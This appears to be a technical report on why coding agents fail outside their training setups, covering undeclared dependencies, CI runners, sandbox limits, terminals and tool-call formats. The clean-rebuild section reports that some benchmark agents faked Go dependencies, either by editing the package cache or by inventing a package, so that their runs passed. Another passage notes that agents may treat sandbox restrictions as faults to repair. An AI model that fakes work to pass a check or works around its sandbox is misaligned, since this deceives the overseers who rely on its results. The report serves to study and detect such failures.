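The rule copies EnvBench's criterion, but it gives partial credit and relies on another model's guesses. In a repository with 12 missing imports, it would give 0.88 to a script that does nothing and 0 to one that installs everything and then crashes on its last line. Even so, training didn't lead the model to write empty scripts, and the average share of missing imports that its scripts fixed rose from 4.4% to 27.2%.

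The next table gives the number of tasks solved. EnvBench has 329 repositories, Repo2Run has 420, and Terminal-Bench has 80 tasks in the version used here. The EnvBench column is an average over five runs. The other two columns count a task as solved if any attempt worked, with five attempts on Repo2Run and ten on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | EnvBench, average run | Repo2Run | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
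| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.6 | 32 | 8 |
| After imitation only | 13.0 | 98 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 11.8 | 77 | 9 |
| After both (PIPer) | 19 | 103 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 71 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 106 | 45 |

Training clearly improved the scripts, and each stage helped. The EnvBench figures include the 228 training repositories, so the Repo2Run results are better evidence that the model learned a general skill. None of Repo2Run's repositories appear in EnvBench, and it uses a different success criterion, yet the model solved three times as many cases as it had before training. It also did better on Repo2Run than Qwen3-32B, whose scripts it had imitated, possibly because the team had removed the larger model's crashing scripts from the training data.

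Absolute success rates on EnvBench remained low. The average of 19 solved repositories is under 6% of the total, compared with about 8% for GPT-5 and two thirds of a sample for human experts. Writing a script without seeing any output is a severe restriction, and Kovrigin and colleagues expect training with feedback from the machine to improve the results further.

The skill did not carry over to interactive work. On Terminal-Bench, where the model has to run commands and respond to their output, PIPer solved four tasks, while the untrained model solved eight. Kovrigin and colleagues still call this reasonable performance and take it as a sign of better terminal skills in general. The drop could be chance, but it doesn't support their conclusion. The lowest score, two tasks, came after training by imitation alone, while reinforcement learning alone left the result almost unchanged. Learning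 to produce a finished script in a single answer may have weakened the model's ability to work in steps.

The model also can't run environment checks during this kind of training, so it gets no practice with them. Every script in the EnvBench and Repo2Run tests ran in the same base environment, which already had pyenv, Poetry, conda and several versions of Python. PIPer may therefore have learned to rely on these tools, and neither benchmark would detect this. Running the same repositories with the same prompt but a different base image would show how much of the improvement depends on the original environment.

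## Code that passes on the agent's machine and fails in continuous integration

Code that passes every test on an agent's machine can fail on others if it depends on something the agent did by hand, such as installing a package or setting an environment variable, and no file in the repository records that step. The failure often appears in continuous integration (CI), where the tests run on a separate machine called a runner.

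### What the repository leaves out

Semaphore (2026), a CI company, gives a typical case. A JavaScript project uses the package `uuid` but doesn't list it in `package.json`. The test passes on the developer's laptop because someone once installed `uuid` there. It fails on the runner, which installs only what `package.json` and the lock file declare and so can't find the module. The fix is to add `uuid` to `package.json`.

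Python makes this mistake especially easy. `npm install uuid` adds the package to `package.json` by default, but `pip install` changes no file in the repository, so the agent has to declare the package in a separate step. Other requirements can also go unrecorded. The blog post *The Coding Agent That Passes Locally and Fails in CI* (tianpan.co, 2026) lists a missing command-line program, an undeclared environment variable, and a version of Node.js that depends on a tool the runner lacks.

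| | Developer's workstation | CI runner |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Committed files, plus ignored or forgotten ones such as `.env` | A clean checkout of the committed files |
| Packages | Anything people or agents have installed over the years | The runner's image, plus what the project declares |
| Versions | Usually one language version at a time | Often a matrix, with one job for each combination of system and version |
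| Credentials | Saved logins for package registries and cloud services | Only the secrets that someone has given the job |
| Terminal | A person can answer a question | Nobody can, so a command that waits for input hangs or fails |
| Clock | Local time zone | Usually UTC |

A difference in time zone can cause failures even when every package is declared. In an example from GitHub's documentation, a test that calls `date.today()` near midnight gets one date on a laptop and another on a runner set to UTC. Using a fixed time zone in the code prevents this.

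SWE-bench tasks give agents little practice at declaring dependencies, because the grader's container already has the packages that the human fix needs.

### One change on three versions of Python

In this made-up example, a program supports Python 3.10 and later, and CI tests it on 3.10, 3.11 and 3.12. An agent working on 3.12 has to let users save their settings in TOML, a common configuration format. Python's built-in `tomllib` module can read TOML but can't write it, so the agent runs `pip install tomli-w` and imports both modules. All its tests pass.

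Each CI job installs the project and pytest on a clean machine. The last column shows what happens to a user on Python 3.10 who installs only the program.

| State of the repository | CI on 3.10 | CI on 3.11 and 3.12 | User on 3.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first version | `No module named 'tomllib'` | `No module named 'tomli_w'` | Crashes |
| `tomli-w` declared | `No module named 'tomllib'` | Passes | Crashes |
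| Code uses `tomli` on 3.10, but the project doesn't declare it | Passes | Passes | `No module named 'tomli'` |
| `tomli` declared for 3.10 | Passes | Passes | Works |

The first version doesn't declare `tomli-w` as a dependency, and it uses `tomllib`, which exists only in Python 3.11 and later. On 3.10, the separate package `tomli` does the same job.

In the third row, every CI job passes although the program is still broken. On Python 3.10, pytest itself depends on `tomli`, so installing the test runner also supplies the package that the program forgot to declare. The complete repair needs these lines in `pyproject.toml`:

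```
dependencies = [
    "tomli-w>=1.0",
    "tomli>=2.0; python_version < '3.11'",
]
```

and these in the code:

```
import sys

if sys.version_info >= (3, 11):
    import tomllib
else:
    import tomli as tomllib
```

### How often a project runs from its own declarations

In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each write 50 small programs, such as a ZIP archive manager, in each of Python, JavaScript, Java and C++, for a total of 600 projects. In the prompt, they described a clean Ubuntu machine with only the language's own tools and asked for a manifest (the file that declares a project's dependencies) listing every direct and indirect dependency with an exact version. They then ran each project in a matching container. If it failed, they gave the agent the error and let it try again, up to ten times.

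The table shows how many projects ran on the first attempt. The Java figures for Codex and Gemini follow from other numbers in the paper.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 96% | 18% | 36% |
| Codex | 88% | 88% | 44–88% | 44% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 32% | 84% | about 50% | 80% |

Together, these rates mean that 62% to 66% of the 600 projects ran from their declared dependencies alone. After the repair attempts, at least 94% ran for every agent and language, so a benchmark that scored only the final result would miss most of the difference. The paper describes Python as having the highest first-attempt success, but its figures average 69% for Python and 89% for JavaScript.

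Vangala and Malik found that a missing system library, such as OpenSSL, stopped the build in 28 of Claude Code's 32 C++ failures, 5 of Codex's 28 and none of Gemini's 10. These 33 cases make up 47% of all C++ failures, slightly less than the majority that the paper claims. The prompt described a machine without these libraries, but the agents assumed they were installed. The agents fixed all 33 cases once they saw the error, so the assumption looks more like habit than missing knowledge. Vangala and Malik attribute the pattern to training data, but they did not compare models before and after training.

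A failure in the clean container doesn't prove that the project had ever worked for the agent. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, an earlier study from the same group, found that many failures had nothing to do with the machine. They tested 300 projects in three languages, and 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The other 95 failed for these reasons:

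- 50 had bugs in the code, some of them wrong assumptions about where files were.
- 16 were too malformed to process.
- 15 had other problems, including version conflicts.
- 10 had a missing package declaration.
- 4 had conflicts with the system.

Missing declarations therefore broke only about 3% of the projects in that study. The study also found that projects load 13.5 times as many packages as they declare, but this ratio doesn't measure failures, because package managers install indirect dependencies automatically. In the newer paper's example, a project that declares only `pandas` also gets five other packages and runs normally.

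In the newer study, 62% of the packages that JavaScript projects loaded were "hidden", meaning that the program loaded them but the first manifest didn't list them. Many of these are installed automatically as dependencies of a declared package. Unless the project has a lock file, nothing fixes their versions, so CI can install a newer release than the one the agent tested.

Results for the same agent and language also changed a lot between the studies. All of Gemini's Python projects ran in the first study, but only 32% did in the second. Claude's success rate in Java fell from 80% to 18%. The studies used different models and tasks. The second study's prompt also required exact versions of indirect dependencies, which may have lowered success rates, since one incompatible version can stop the whole installation. Projects with longer manifests did fail more often in Python, Java and C++,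 although this may be because harder projects need more packages. Neither study is a good basis for choosing an agent for a particular language.

### Different packages on every run

Vangala and Malik also ran Claude Code two more times on every task, each time in a new conversation. They compared the declared packages in two runs, $A$ and $B$, by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

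$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A value of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. The average was 0.11 for Python, 0.14 for Java, 0.07 for JavaScript and 0.09 for C++. None of the 183 task-language combinations in this comparison produced the same list in all three runs.

Part of the disagreement could come from how thoroughly the agent lists indirect dependencies. If one run declares only `pandas` and another also lists the five packages that come with it, they score 0.17 even though they install the same packages. But this can't explain most of the disagreement, because in every language more than three quarters of the tasks had no package that appeared in all three runs.

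Many of the packages were also optional. Claude Code added outside packages in about 92% of the tasks that needed only the language's standard library. When several libraries would work and none is necessary, it's not surprising that the choice varies. A CI runner prepared for one version of a program may therefore lack packages that the next version needs, and a security review of the first version's packages doesn't cover the new ones.

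### Leftovers that break a grade

Changes to a machine can also make a patch fail when it might have passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures from runs of three models in several harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, put a different copy of Node.js on the agent's path than the grader used. Some JavaScript packages contain native modules, compiled code that often works only with certain versions of Node.js. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a native module with the copy on its path, and the grader then crashed on that module.

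The 13 runs counted as failures. They make up only 0.3% of the 3,852 runs in those two harnesses, but all three models had at least two. These failures differ from an agent choosing the wrong interpreter while it works, because running `node --version` would have shown only the agent's own Node.js version, not the grader's.

In this comparison, Dan and colleagues graded each run in the container the agent had used. Grading in a new container from a fresh image would probably have avoided the crashes, because projects normally keep installed packages out of Git, so the rebuilt module would not have been carried over.

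They also found a less obvious leftover, the compiled copies of source files that Python saves. Python reuses a copy if the source file's size and timestamp haven't changed. One agent set its edits aside with `git stash` and then restored them. The edited file had the same size and timestamp as the original, so the grader ran the saved copy of the original code. The benchmark's grader now deletes these copies before testing.

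### Rebuilding in a fresh container

The most direct way for an agent to find hidden machine state is to throw the machine away and build the project again. ICAE-Bench does this for grading, starting from the image the agent began with. Besides scripting every installation step and avoiding absolute paths, Peng and colleagues require agents to follow these rules:

- Declare libraries in the language's usual file, such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json`.
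- Include system packages in the installation commands, and write these so that running them twice does no harm.
- Delete build folders such as `node_modules` and `build`, then run the example tests again.

The final container may have no network, so a test script that downloads packages can fail even if every dependency is declared correctly. It is safest to use only the standard library and packages copied into the repository.

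Some agents still delivered projects that didn't run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had 25 projects out of 480 in which a build or runtime error kept at least one group of tests from producing any output. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 170 such projects and MiniMax-M2.5 had 209. These counts include ordinary crashes in the code as well as missing dependencies.

A developer's agent can do a simple version of the check with two commands. For the TOML example, they would be:

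```
git clone . /tmp/check
docker run --rm -v /tmp/check:/src -w /src python:3.10 \
  sh -c "pip install . pytest && pytest"
```

`git clone` copies only committed files, so the check also reveals a file the agent forgot to commit. The check would fail on the agent's first version because `tomllib` is missing.

A clean rebuild can also expose faked dependencies. When agents in SWE-Bench Pro V2 couldn't download a Go package, some edited the local package cache or made up a version of it. These runs passed in the agent's own container, but Dan and colleagues caught them by applying only the patch to a fresh image. A rebuild won't catch an imitation library that is part of the patch, so they also inspect the patches for signs of one.

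The check can't find assumptions that the image happens to satisfy. For example, the standard `python:3.10` image comes with PostgreSQL's development files, so psycopg2 can compile there but fail on a smaller image. In the third row of the TOML table, the check would pass because it installs pytest. An extra step that installs only the program and starts it would reveal the missing `tomli`.

One container also covers only one operating system and one language version, and it can't show what will happen when a new release of a dependency comes out. The check won't detect a missing package if the tests never reach a line that imports it. Vangala and Malik's method has the same weakness because it records only the packages that a program loads during one run.

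Running the project's real CI and showing the agent the result avoids some of these gaps, because CI tests the code on the systems and versions the project has chosen. CircleCI had agents build a Snake game in ten runs, all of which passed their local tests. The CI pipeline passed in one of the five runs without CI feedback, and in all five runs where the agent saw the pipeline's status after each push. The experiment is tiny, and CircleCI has an interest in the result because it sells a CI service. A pipeline can also fail over code formatting or other project rules, so the four failures don't necessarily involve hidden machine state.

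## Network limits, permissions and terminals

A command that suits the project and the operating system can still fail because the agent isn't allowed to run it. In a training container, the agent often runs as root and nobody has to approve its commands. On a laptop, the harness may block the network, protect some folders or pause for the developer's approval. Commands can also hang while waiting for input that nobody provides.

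### How Codex and Claude Code restrict commands

Both products can run commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a command and every process it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package managers and test runners inherit these limits. A blocked action therefore usually appears as an error from one of these programs. The table gives the defaults from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

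| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No (the next three rows apply once the user turns it on) |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project and one temporary folder |
| The project's `.git` folder | Read-only | Writable, except for hooks and settings |
| Network | Off | Each new host needs approval |
| Enforcement on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
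| Enforcement on Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap |
| Enforcement on Windows | OpenAI's own sandbox | None, except inside WSL2 |

Seatbelt comes with macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a command a restricted view of the files and network, and seccomp blocks selected requests to the operating system. In both products, commands can still read most files on the machine.

Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026) that when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run without limits. The team considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine from Microsoft that would have been closer to a training container. They rejected it partly because Codex has to work with the developer's own files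 and tools.

The first version of Codex's Windows sandbox ran commands from the developer's account and allowed a write only if both the developer and a sandbox identity had permission. It blocked network access mainly through settings that sent traffic to a dead address. The current version runs commands from separate Windows accounts that Codex creates, and a firewall rule blocks one of them from the network. Creating these accounts requires an administrator. On company laptops that don't allow this, Codex can fall back to the earlier design, so the same command may produce different errors on two Windows machines.

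The harness also has to describe these limits to the model. In January 2026, OpenAI changed Codex to send the model a message about the sandbox, approval and network settings at the start of a session and whenever those settings change. This change appears in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of Codex's open-source code. Codex separately gives the model the current folder, the writable folders and the name of the shell. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the harness names the blocked host in the command's output, so the model gets this information after the failure.

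If a Codex model runs `pip install` after reading that the network is off, it may be acting out of habit or asking for approval in the normal way, but it isn't missing information. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, some models did not support the sandbox when Cursor introduced it, and the editor used its older list of approved commands for them. This may mean models need some adaptation before they work well inside a sandbox.

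An agent can also treat a deliberate restriction as a fault to repair, which is a security problem rather than the kind of malfunction this section covers.

### Network errors that point to the wrong cause

An agent accustomed to unrestricted network access will usually try to download a missing package. If the network is restricted, the resulting error often looks like a different problem.

| Message | Cause | Likely misreading | Correct response |
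|---|---|---|---|
| `Temporary failure in name resolution` | The sandbox gives the command no direct route to the network | The site is down, so try again | Try one other host, then ask for access |
| `403` during a download | Claude Code's proxy blocks the host | The package is private or needs a login | Ask the user to allow the host |
| `Failed to connect to 127.0.0.1 port 9` | Codex's fallback sandbox on Windows sends traffic to this dead address | A local server has crashed | Treat the network as off |
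| `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` | A company proxy replaces the site's certificate with its own | The package site is broken or unsafe | Use the company's certificate or package registry |
| `Connection refused` from `localhost:5432` | The sandbox separates the command from the developer's database | PostgreSQL isn't running | Ask the user to approve access to the database |

Git's SSH errors are especially misleading in the Windows fallback sandbox. Codex replaces the SSH program with a command that exits immediately, so Git reports that it could not read from the remote repository and suggests checking the access rights. An agent could spend many steps examining SSH keys that work.

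A network connection that works in one program may fail in another. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved hosts. `curl` and npm use the proxy, but most database drivers ignore it and fail even when the user has approved the host. On macOS, Git can reach an approved host over HTTPS but not over SSH. An environment check should therefore use the same program and protocol as the task.

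Network access can also change within a single task. In Codex's cloud version, a setup script installs the project's dependencies with full network access, and the agent then works offline by default. A `pip install` line in the setup script therefore shows only that the network was available during setup. If the agent needs another package, it can declare the dependency in the repository and tell the user that it could not install the package or run the affected tests.

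An agent can also wrongly assume that it has no network access, and this mistake produces no error message. An agent trained offline may never look for documentation and instead write code for a library version it remembers. Even when `curl` fails, the agent may still have access to documentation. Codex's web search tool returns results from OpenAI's stored index by default, even when shell commands are offline. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. An agent should check its list of tools before concluding that it can't look something up.

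### How much the missing network matters

*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark on writing documentation for users, has one of the few counts of blocked network requests. Of 683 offline runs on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable patch, 73 (10.7%) had blocked requests. In 63 of the 73, a correct patch didn't require the network. Agents were mostly trying to install dependencies, build the documentation or run formatting tools. In the other 10, agents sought outside information that the patch needed and the task didn't supply.

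Network access might therefore have rescued at most about 1.5% of the reviewed runs. That is reassuring for documentation edits, but fixing most bugs requires more installed packages. The review also left out tasks that at least one agent solved, so 10.7% isn't an estimate for all runs.

Network access seems to matter more for environment setup, where RepoLaunch built fewer projects without web search. Its commands could download packages with or without search, so the comparison isolates the effect of search. There seems to be no equally direct test of whether agents trained offline search less when they have web access.

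Some benchmark builders tell agents about an environment's limits instead of leaving agents to discover them. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues added an environment fact, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a dependency, to the instructions of five tasks.

### From root to an ordinary account

The earlier fix for psycopg2, `apt-get install libpq-dev`, works for root in a container. From an ordinary account on an Ubuntu laptop, the same command fails:

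```
E: Could not open lock file /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend - open (13: Permission denied)
```

An agent may notice "lock file" in the error message and wait for another installation to finish, although the cause is at the end of the line. If it tries again with `sudo`, which runs a command as root, it may get the error `a terminal is required to read the password`. It should then give the user the exact command to run, or use a precompiled version of the package that needs no system library. `npm install -g` can also fail, with `EACCES`, because it writes to a shared system folder. Installing the package inside the project usually avoids this.

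The account that runs the tests can also change their results. Root ignores most file permissions, so a test that makes a file read-only and expects a write to fail will pass under an ordinary account but fail under root. An agent that has only worked as root might try to fix the code or the test when neither has a bug.

A sandbox adds restrictions to folders that the developer's account can normally change. Suppose an agent in Codex fixes the invoice program from the earlier example and tries to commit the change. On Linux, it would get an error like this:

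```
fatal: Unable to create '/home/ana/invoices/.git/index.lock': Read-only file system
```

The commit probably failed because Codex protects `.git`. The error looks like a disk fault, but the agent has just edited other files in the same project. The agent should ask for approval or leave the commit to the developer. If the message ends with `File exists` instead, another Git process may be running, or an earlier one may have stopped without removing its lock.

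Claude Code allows ordinary commits but protects files that could change how later commands run, such as shell startup files and the editor settings in `.vscode`. Switching to a branch with a different version of one of these files can fail with `unable to unlink old`. An agent might mistake this for a merge conflict or a damaged repository. Anthropic advises users to approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the Git command themselves.

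Some protections cause silent failures. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox deletes a folder named `objects` or `refs` if it appears at the top of the project while a command is running, because such folders could make Git treat the project as a repository's internal storage. A build that writes to a new `objects` folder could finish without an error but lose its output. Temporary files can also seem to disappear. Sandboxed and unsandboxed commands normally use different folders for `$TMPDIR`, so a step that the user approves to run outside the sandbox may not find a file from the step before. Keeping shared temporary files inside the project avoids this problem.

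On Windows, Codex's separate account can't automatically read everything in the developer's personal folder. The setup program grants access to common locations, but Wiesen describes the list as best-effort, and the program keeps applying permissions in the background after the main setup finishes. An agent that can't read a tool's folder may conclude that the tool isn't installed. The user can grant access with `/sandbox-add-read-dir` and the folder's full path.

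If even `ls` fails, the sandbox itself probably isn't working. Inside Docker, bubblewrap can fail with `Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc: Operation not permitted`. According to OpenAI's *Windows* guide, error 1385 usually means that company policy prevents the sandbox accounts from starting commands. Changing the command won't fix either error, so the agent should report the full message to the user.

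Measurements of permission limits are scarce. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that they most often request exceptions for internet access. These findings come from one company with an interest in the result, and they don't show what share of commands the sandbox refuses or how often a refusal makes an agent fail. OpenAI records how often its employees' network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, so companies evidently have data that could partly answer these questions.

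### Commands that wait

Many programs check whether their output is going to a terminal or to another program. Some harnesses capture output through a pipe, and programs then often skip questions and exit when they finish. Other harnesses provide a pseudo-terminal, which makes programs behave as if a person were watching. A command that always finished in training with a pipe can wait forever for input in a pseudo-terminal. On Windows, Codex uses the system's pseudo-terminal, ConPTY, so it needs Windows 10 version 1809 or later.

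| Command | What the agent sees | Likely misreading | Better command or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git log` | One page of history, then `:` | The command has crashed | `git --no-pager log -n 20` |
| `git commit` | An editor, or `Terminal is dumb, but EDITOR unset` | Git isn't set up properly | `git commit -m "message"` |
| `git push` | A request for a username | The repository address is wrong | Ask the user to log in |
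| `vitest`, a JavaScript test runner | All tests pass, then `Waiting for file changes` | One test never finishes | `vitest run` |
| `npm run dev` | A local web address, and the command never returns | The server failed to start | Run it in the background, request a page, then stop it |

A sandbox can also make a command hang. The JavaScript test runner jest can use a program called watchman to find changed files, and watchman doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The agent may look for an infinite loop in its own code, when running `jest --no-watchman` would solve the problem.

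An agent usually tests a web server by starting it in one command and requesting a page in the next. This works in a container but fails in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, which gives each command its own private `localhost`, so the second command can't find the server. There, the agent has to start the server, request the page and stop the server in a single command.

A server left running can mislead the agent later. Suppose the agent changes a setting and starts a second copy of a web server while the first is still using port 5173. Some development servers then choose 5174 automatically. If the agent keeps requesting pages from 5173, it is testing the old copy and may decide that its change had no effect. Checking the address in the new server's output prevents this.

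### Time limits on commands

Harnesses often stop a command after a fixed time. The agent then usually gets a timeout notice or an exit status such as 124, neither of which shows whether the program was stuck or just slow. If the agent runs `pytest | tail -20` to keep the output short, a timeout leaves no output at all, because `tail` prints nothing until pytest finishes. Running the tests in the background and sending their output to a file lets the agent check whether they are still making progress.

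Killing a command can also break the next one. Dan and colleagues had to make their grader remove Git lock files left behind by killed commands. An agent that finds such a lock should check that no Git process is running before it deletes the file.

The comparison of three open-weight models across harnesses also gives some evidence on time limits. The mini-swe-agent harness stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit.

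| Model | mini-swe-agent, 30-second limit | Pi, no limit | OpenCode, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

If the limit were a serious obstacle, the first column should be clearly the lowest. But for Inkling, the harness with the limit beat one of the harnesses without it by almost 6 points. Agents under the limit spent some of their time waiting for background jobs, so they had evidently learned to run long commands in the background. The harnesses also gave the models different tools, which could hide a modest effect of the limit. The result is good evidence that strong agents can cope with a short limit, at least when the tests they need are small.

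A limit on the whole task is different because the agent can't continue in the background after it. Dan and colleagues gave each run 50 minutes, and 78 of the 642 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline. Of those, 65 (83%) still passed with the agent's latest patch, compared with about 96% of its other runs. Harder tasks take longer, so the time limit probably explains only part of this difference.

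Agents can avoid some timeouts by running only the relevant tests first. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a context file that warned about one repository's slow tests led agents to run the full suite less often, although they solved no more tasks. Skipping tests entirely would be a poor way to save time. For all three models in the harness comparison, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success, after adjusting for harness, programming language and run length. Testing may not have caused the difference, because an agent that is already close to a solution may be more likely to run a final test.

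## Tool-call formats and changes of harness

A model can get used to a harness just as it gets used to `/testbed`. If every training run offered a file editor called `str_replace_editor`, the model may keep calling that name in a harness whose editor is named differently, and the call will fail even if the edit is good. The cross-harness gap is the loss in success when the same model runs in a harness that its training did not include. Published estimates of the loss from changing harness range from almost nothing to 44 points.

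### What a harness fixes

The harness gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. It then searches the model's reply for a tool call, and if the call isn't in the right format, nothing happens on the machine. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three common harnesses that do this very differently. The table also shows how a run normally ends in each.

| | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code and OpenCode |
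|---|---|---|
| Tools | One tool that runs bash commands | A shell, plus tools for reading, searching and editing files |
| Edits | Shell commands, such as `sed` or a short script | An editing tool with its own arguments |
| Long histories | The run stops when the history no longer fits in the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) | The harness condenses older steps |
| End of a run | The model submits with a marker | The model replies without calling a tool |

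Each row can turn into an assumption. A model that tends to announce its plan before acting will end the run at once in a harness that treats a reply without a tool call as the final answer. Harnesses also shorten long output in different ways. If the training harness always kept the last lines of a test log, where the number of failures appears, a model may not detect that a new harness keeps only the first lines.

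The arrangement of the history can matter a lot by itself. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. One sent the model its full conversation, and the other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the first configuration and 72 in the second. The model's weights were the same in both, so a lower score in a new harness may come from the harness giving the model less support rather than from a trained habit.

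A harness can also depend on the machine it runs on. OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time an agent uses them, so they fail offline. Liu and Han had to install the program in advance. Dan and colleagues had to repair some older container images before they could install Pi or OpenCode on them.

### One edit in two formats

In the invoice example from earlier, dates ending in `Z` crash on Python 3.9. One fix is to replace the `Z` with `+00:00`, which Python 3.9 accepts. As a unified diff, the format Git uses for patches, the edit looks like this:

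```
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
@@ -3,2 +3,2 @@
 def parse_date(text):
-    return datetime.fromisoformat(text)
+    return datetime.fromisoformat(text.replace("Z", "+00:00"))
```

The numbers after `@@` give the position of the change, which covers two lines starting at line 3 in both the old and the new version. In a search-and-replace format, the model quotes the old text and then gives the new text:

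```
dates.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return datetime.fromisoformat(text)
=======
    return datetime.fromisoformat(text.replace("Z", "+00:00"))
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Both describe the same change. But if a model writes the second version and the harness passes it to `patch`, the usual Linux program for applying diffs, the output is:

```
patch: **** Only garbage was found in the patch input.
```

If an agent sends a search-and-replace edit to a harness that expects a diff, the edit fails and the file stays unchanged. The agent could misread the error message as pointing to a problem in its code and write a different fix in the same wrong format. Sending a diff to a search-and-replace parser also fails, because the diff contains no search block.

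A model can also make a mistake within the right format. `git apply` rejects a diff as corrupt if the line counts after `@@` are wrong, even when every line of code is correct. A search-and-replace edit typically fails if the quoted text appears twice in the file. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) calls diffs unnatural for language models, since most of the code they learn from has no plus or minus signs at the start of its lines, and uses search-and-replace for its own repair agent.

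In *AiXapply* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 got 56.0% of edits right as diffs, 74.9% with search-and-replace, and 91.6% when it wrote out the whole file, which took about eight times as many tokens as a diff. These were single attempts, so the format should matter less for an agent that can read the error and try again.

These failures usually produce an error. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), diffs and search-and-replace edits never changed the wrong code without an error, but edits that named a function to replace sometimes did when two functions had the same name. Models also differ in how well they handle a given format. On *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a benchmark for understanding diffs, with the search-and-replace format one model scored above 0.9 on every measure and another scored 0 on all of them.

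A strong agent can recover from a parse error in a step or two. But if the model keeps using the tool-call format it learned in training, none of its commands will run.

### Four fine-tuned models in four harnesses

The largest measured gaps come from Thangarajah and colleagues, who built DCAS, a program that translates messages between a harness and a model so that they can run open models in harnesses such as Claude Code. They tested four models that other teams had fine-tuned for coding, along with the two models those teams had started from. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs in OpenHands, and Nex-N1 was trained on runs in a mix of formats. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved within 100 turns.

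| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 50.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (starting model) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |

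SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode's parser couldn't read the model's tool calls. Most runs contained no valid action, so the score barely measures how well the model can code.

Nebius's fall from 49.7% to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent has no such simple explanation. Neither does Nex-N1's fall to 15.6%, which is surprising because its training was the broadest of the four. Nex-N1 kept its full score in Claude Code, so training on mixed formats may have helped there, but it didn't make the model work in every harness.

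The OpenHands scores of all four fine-tuned models come from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured the other three columns. Different settings could therefore explain some of each gap. For example, SERA's published score was measured with a longer context than the model was trained with.

### Whether fine-tuning causes the gap

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the starting models vary less across harnesses. The starting models do vary less when measured in points. Their best and worst scores are 21.0 points apart for Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for Qwen3-30B, compared with 27.8 to 44.2 for the fine-tuned models.

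But a model that starts at 29% can't lose 44 points, so the next table shows what share of its OpenHands score each model keeps in mini-swe-agent.

| Fine-tuned model | Points lost, fine-tuned | Points lost, starting model | Share kept, fine-tuned | Share kept, starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 15.0 | 21.0 | 71% | 28% |
| SERA | 27.8 | 21.0 | 49% | 28% |
| Nex-N1 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 31% | 28% |
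| Nebius | 29.3 | 11.2 | 41% | 56% |

Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its score than any of the three models fine-tuned from it. SWE-Lego also lost fewer points than its starting model, even though all of its training runs came from OpenHands. Only Nebius lost more than its starting model both in points and as a share of its score.

The fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and harness. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where fine-tuning lowered the score from 18.4% to 8.4%. The size of the gain often depended on the harness. Nebius, for example, gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. A developer who plans to use mini-swe-agent would still be better off with Nebius than with Qwen3-30B, but by much less than they would expect from the published score.

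The starting models' drops could partly reflect earlier training on particular tool formats, since Qwen had already trained both models to follow instructions. The table is good evidence that gains from training in one harness can fail to carry over to another, but much weaker evidence that models are insensitive to the harness before fine-tuning.

### Planning as an explanation

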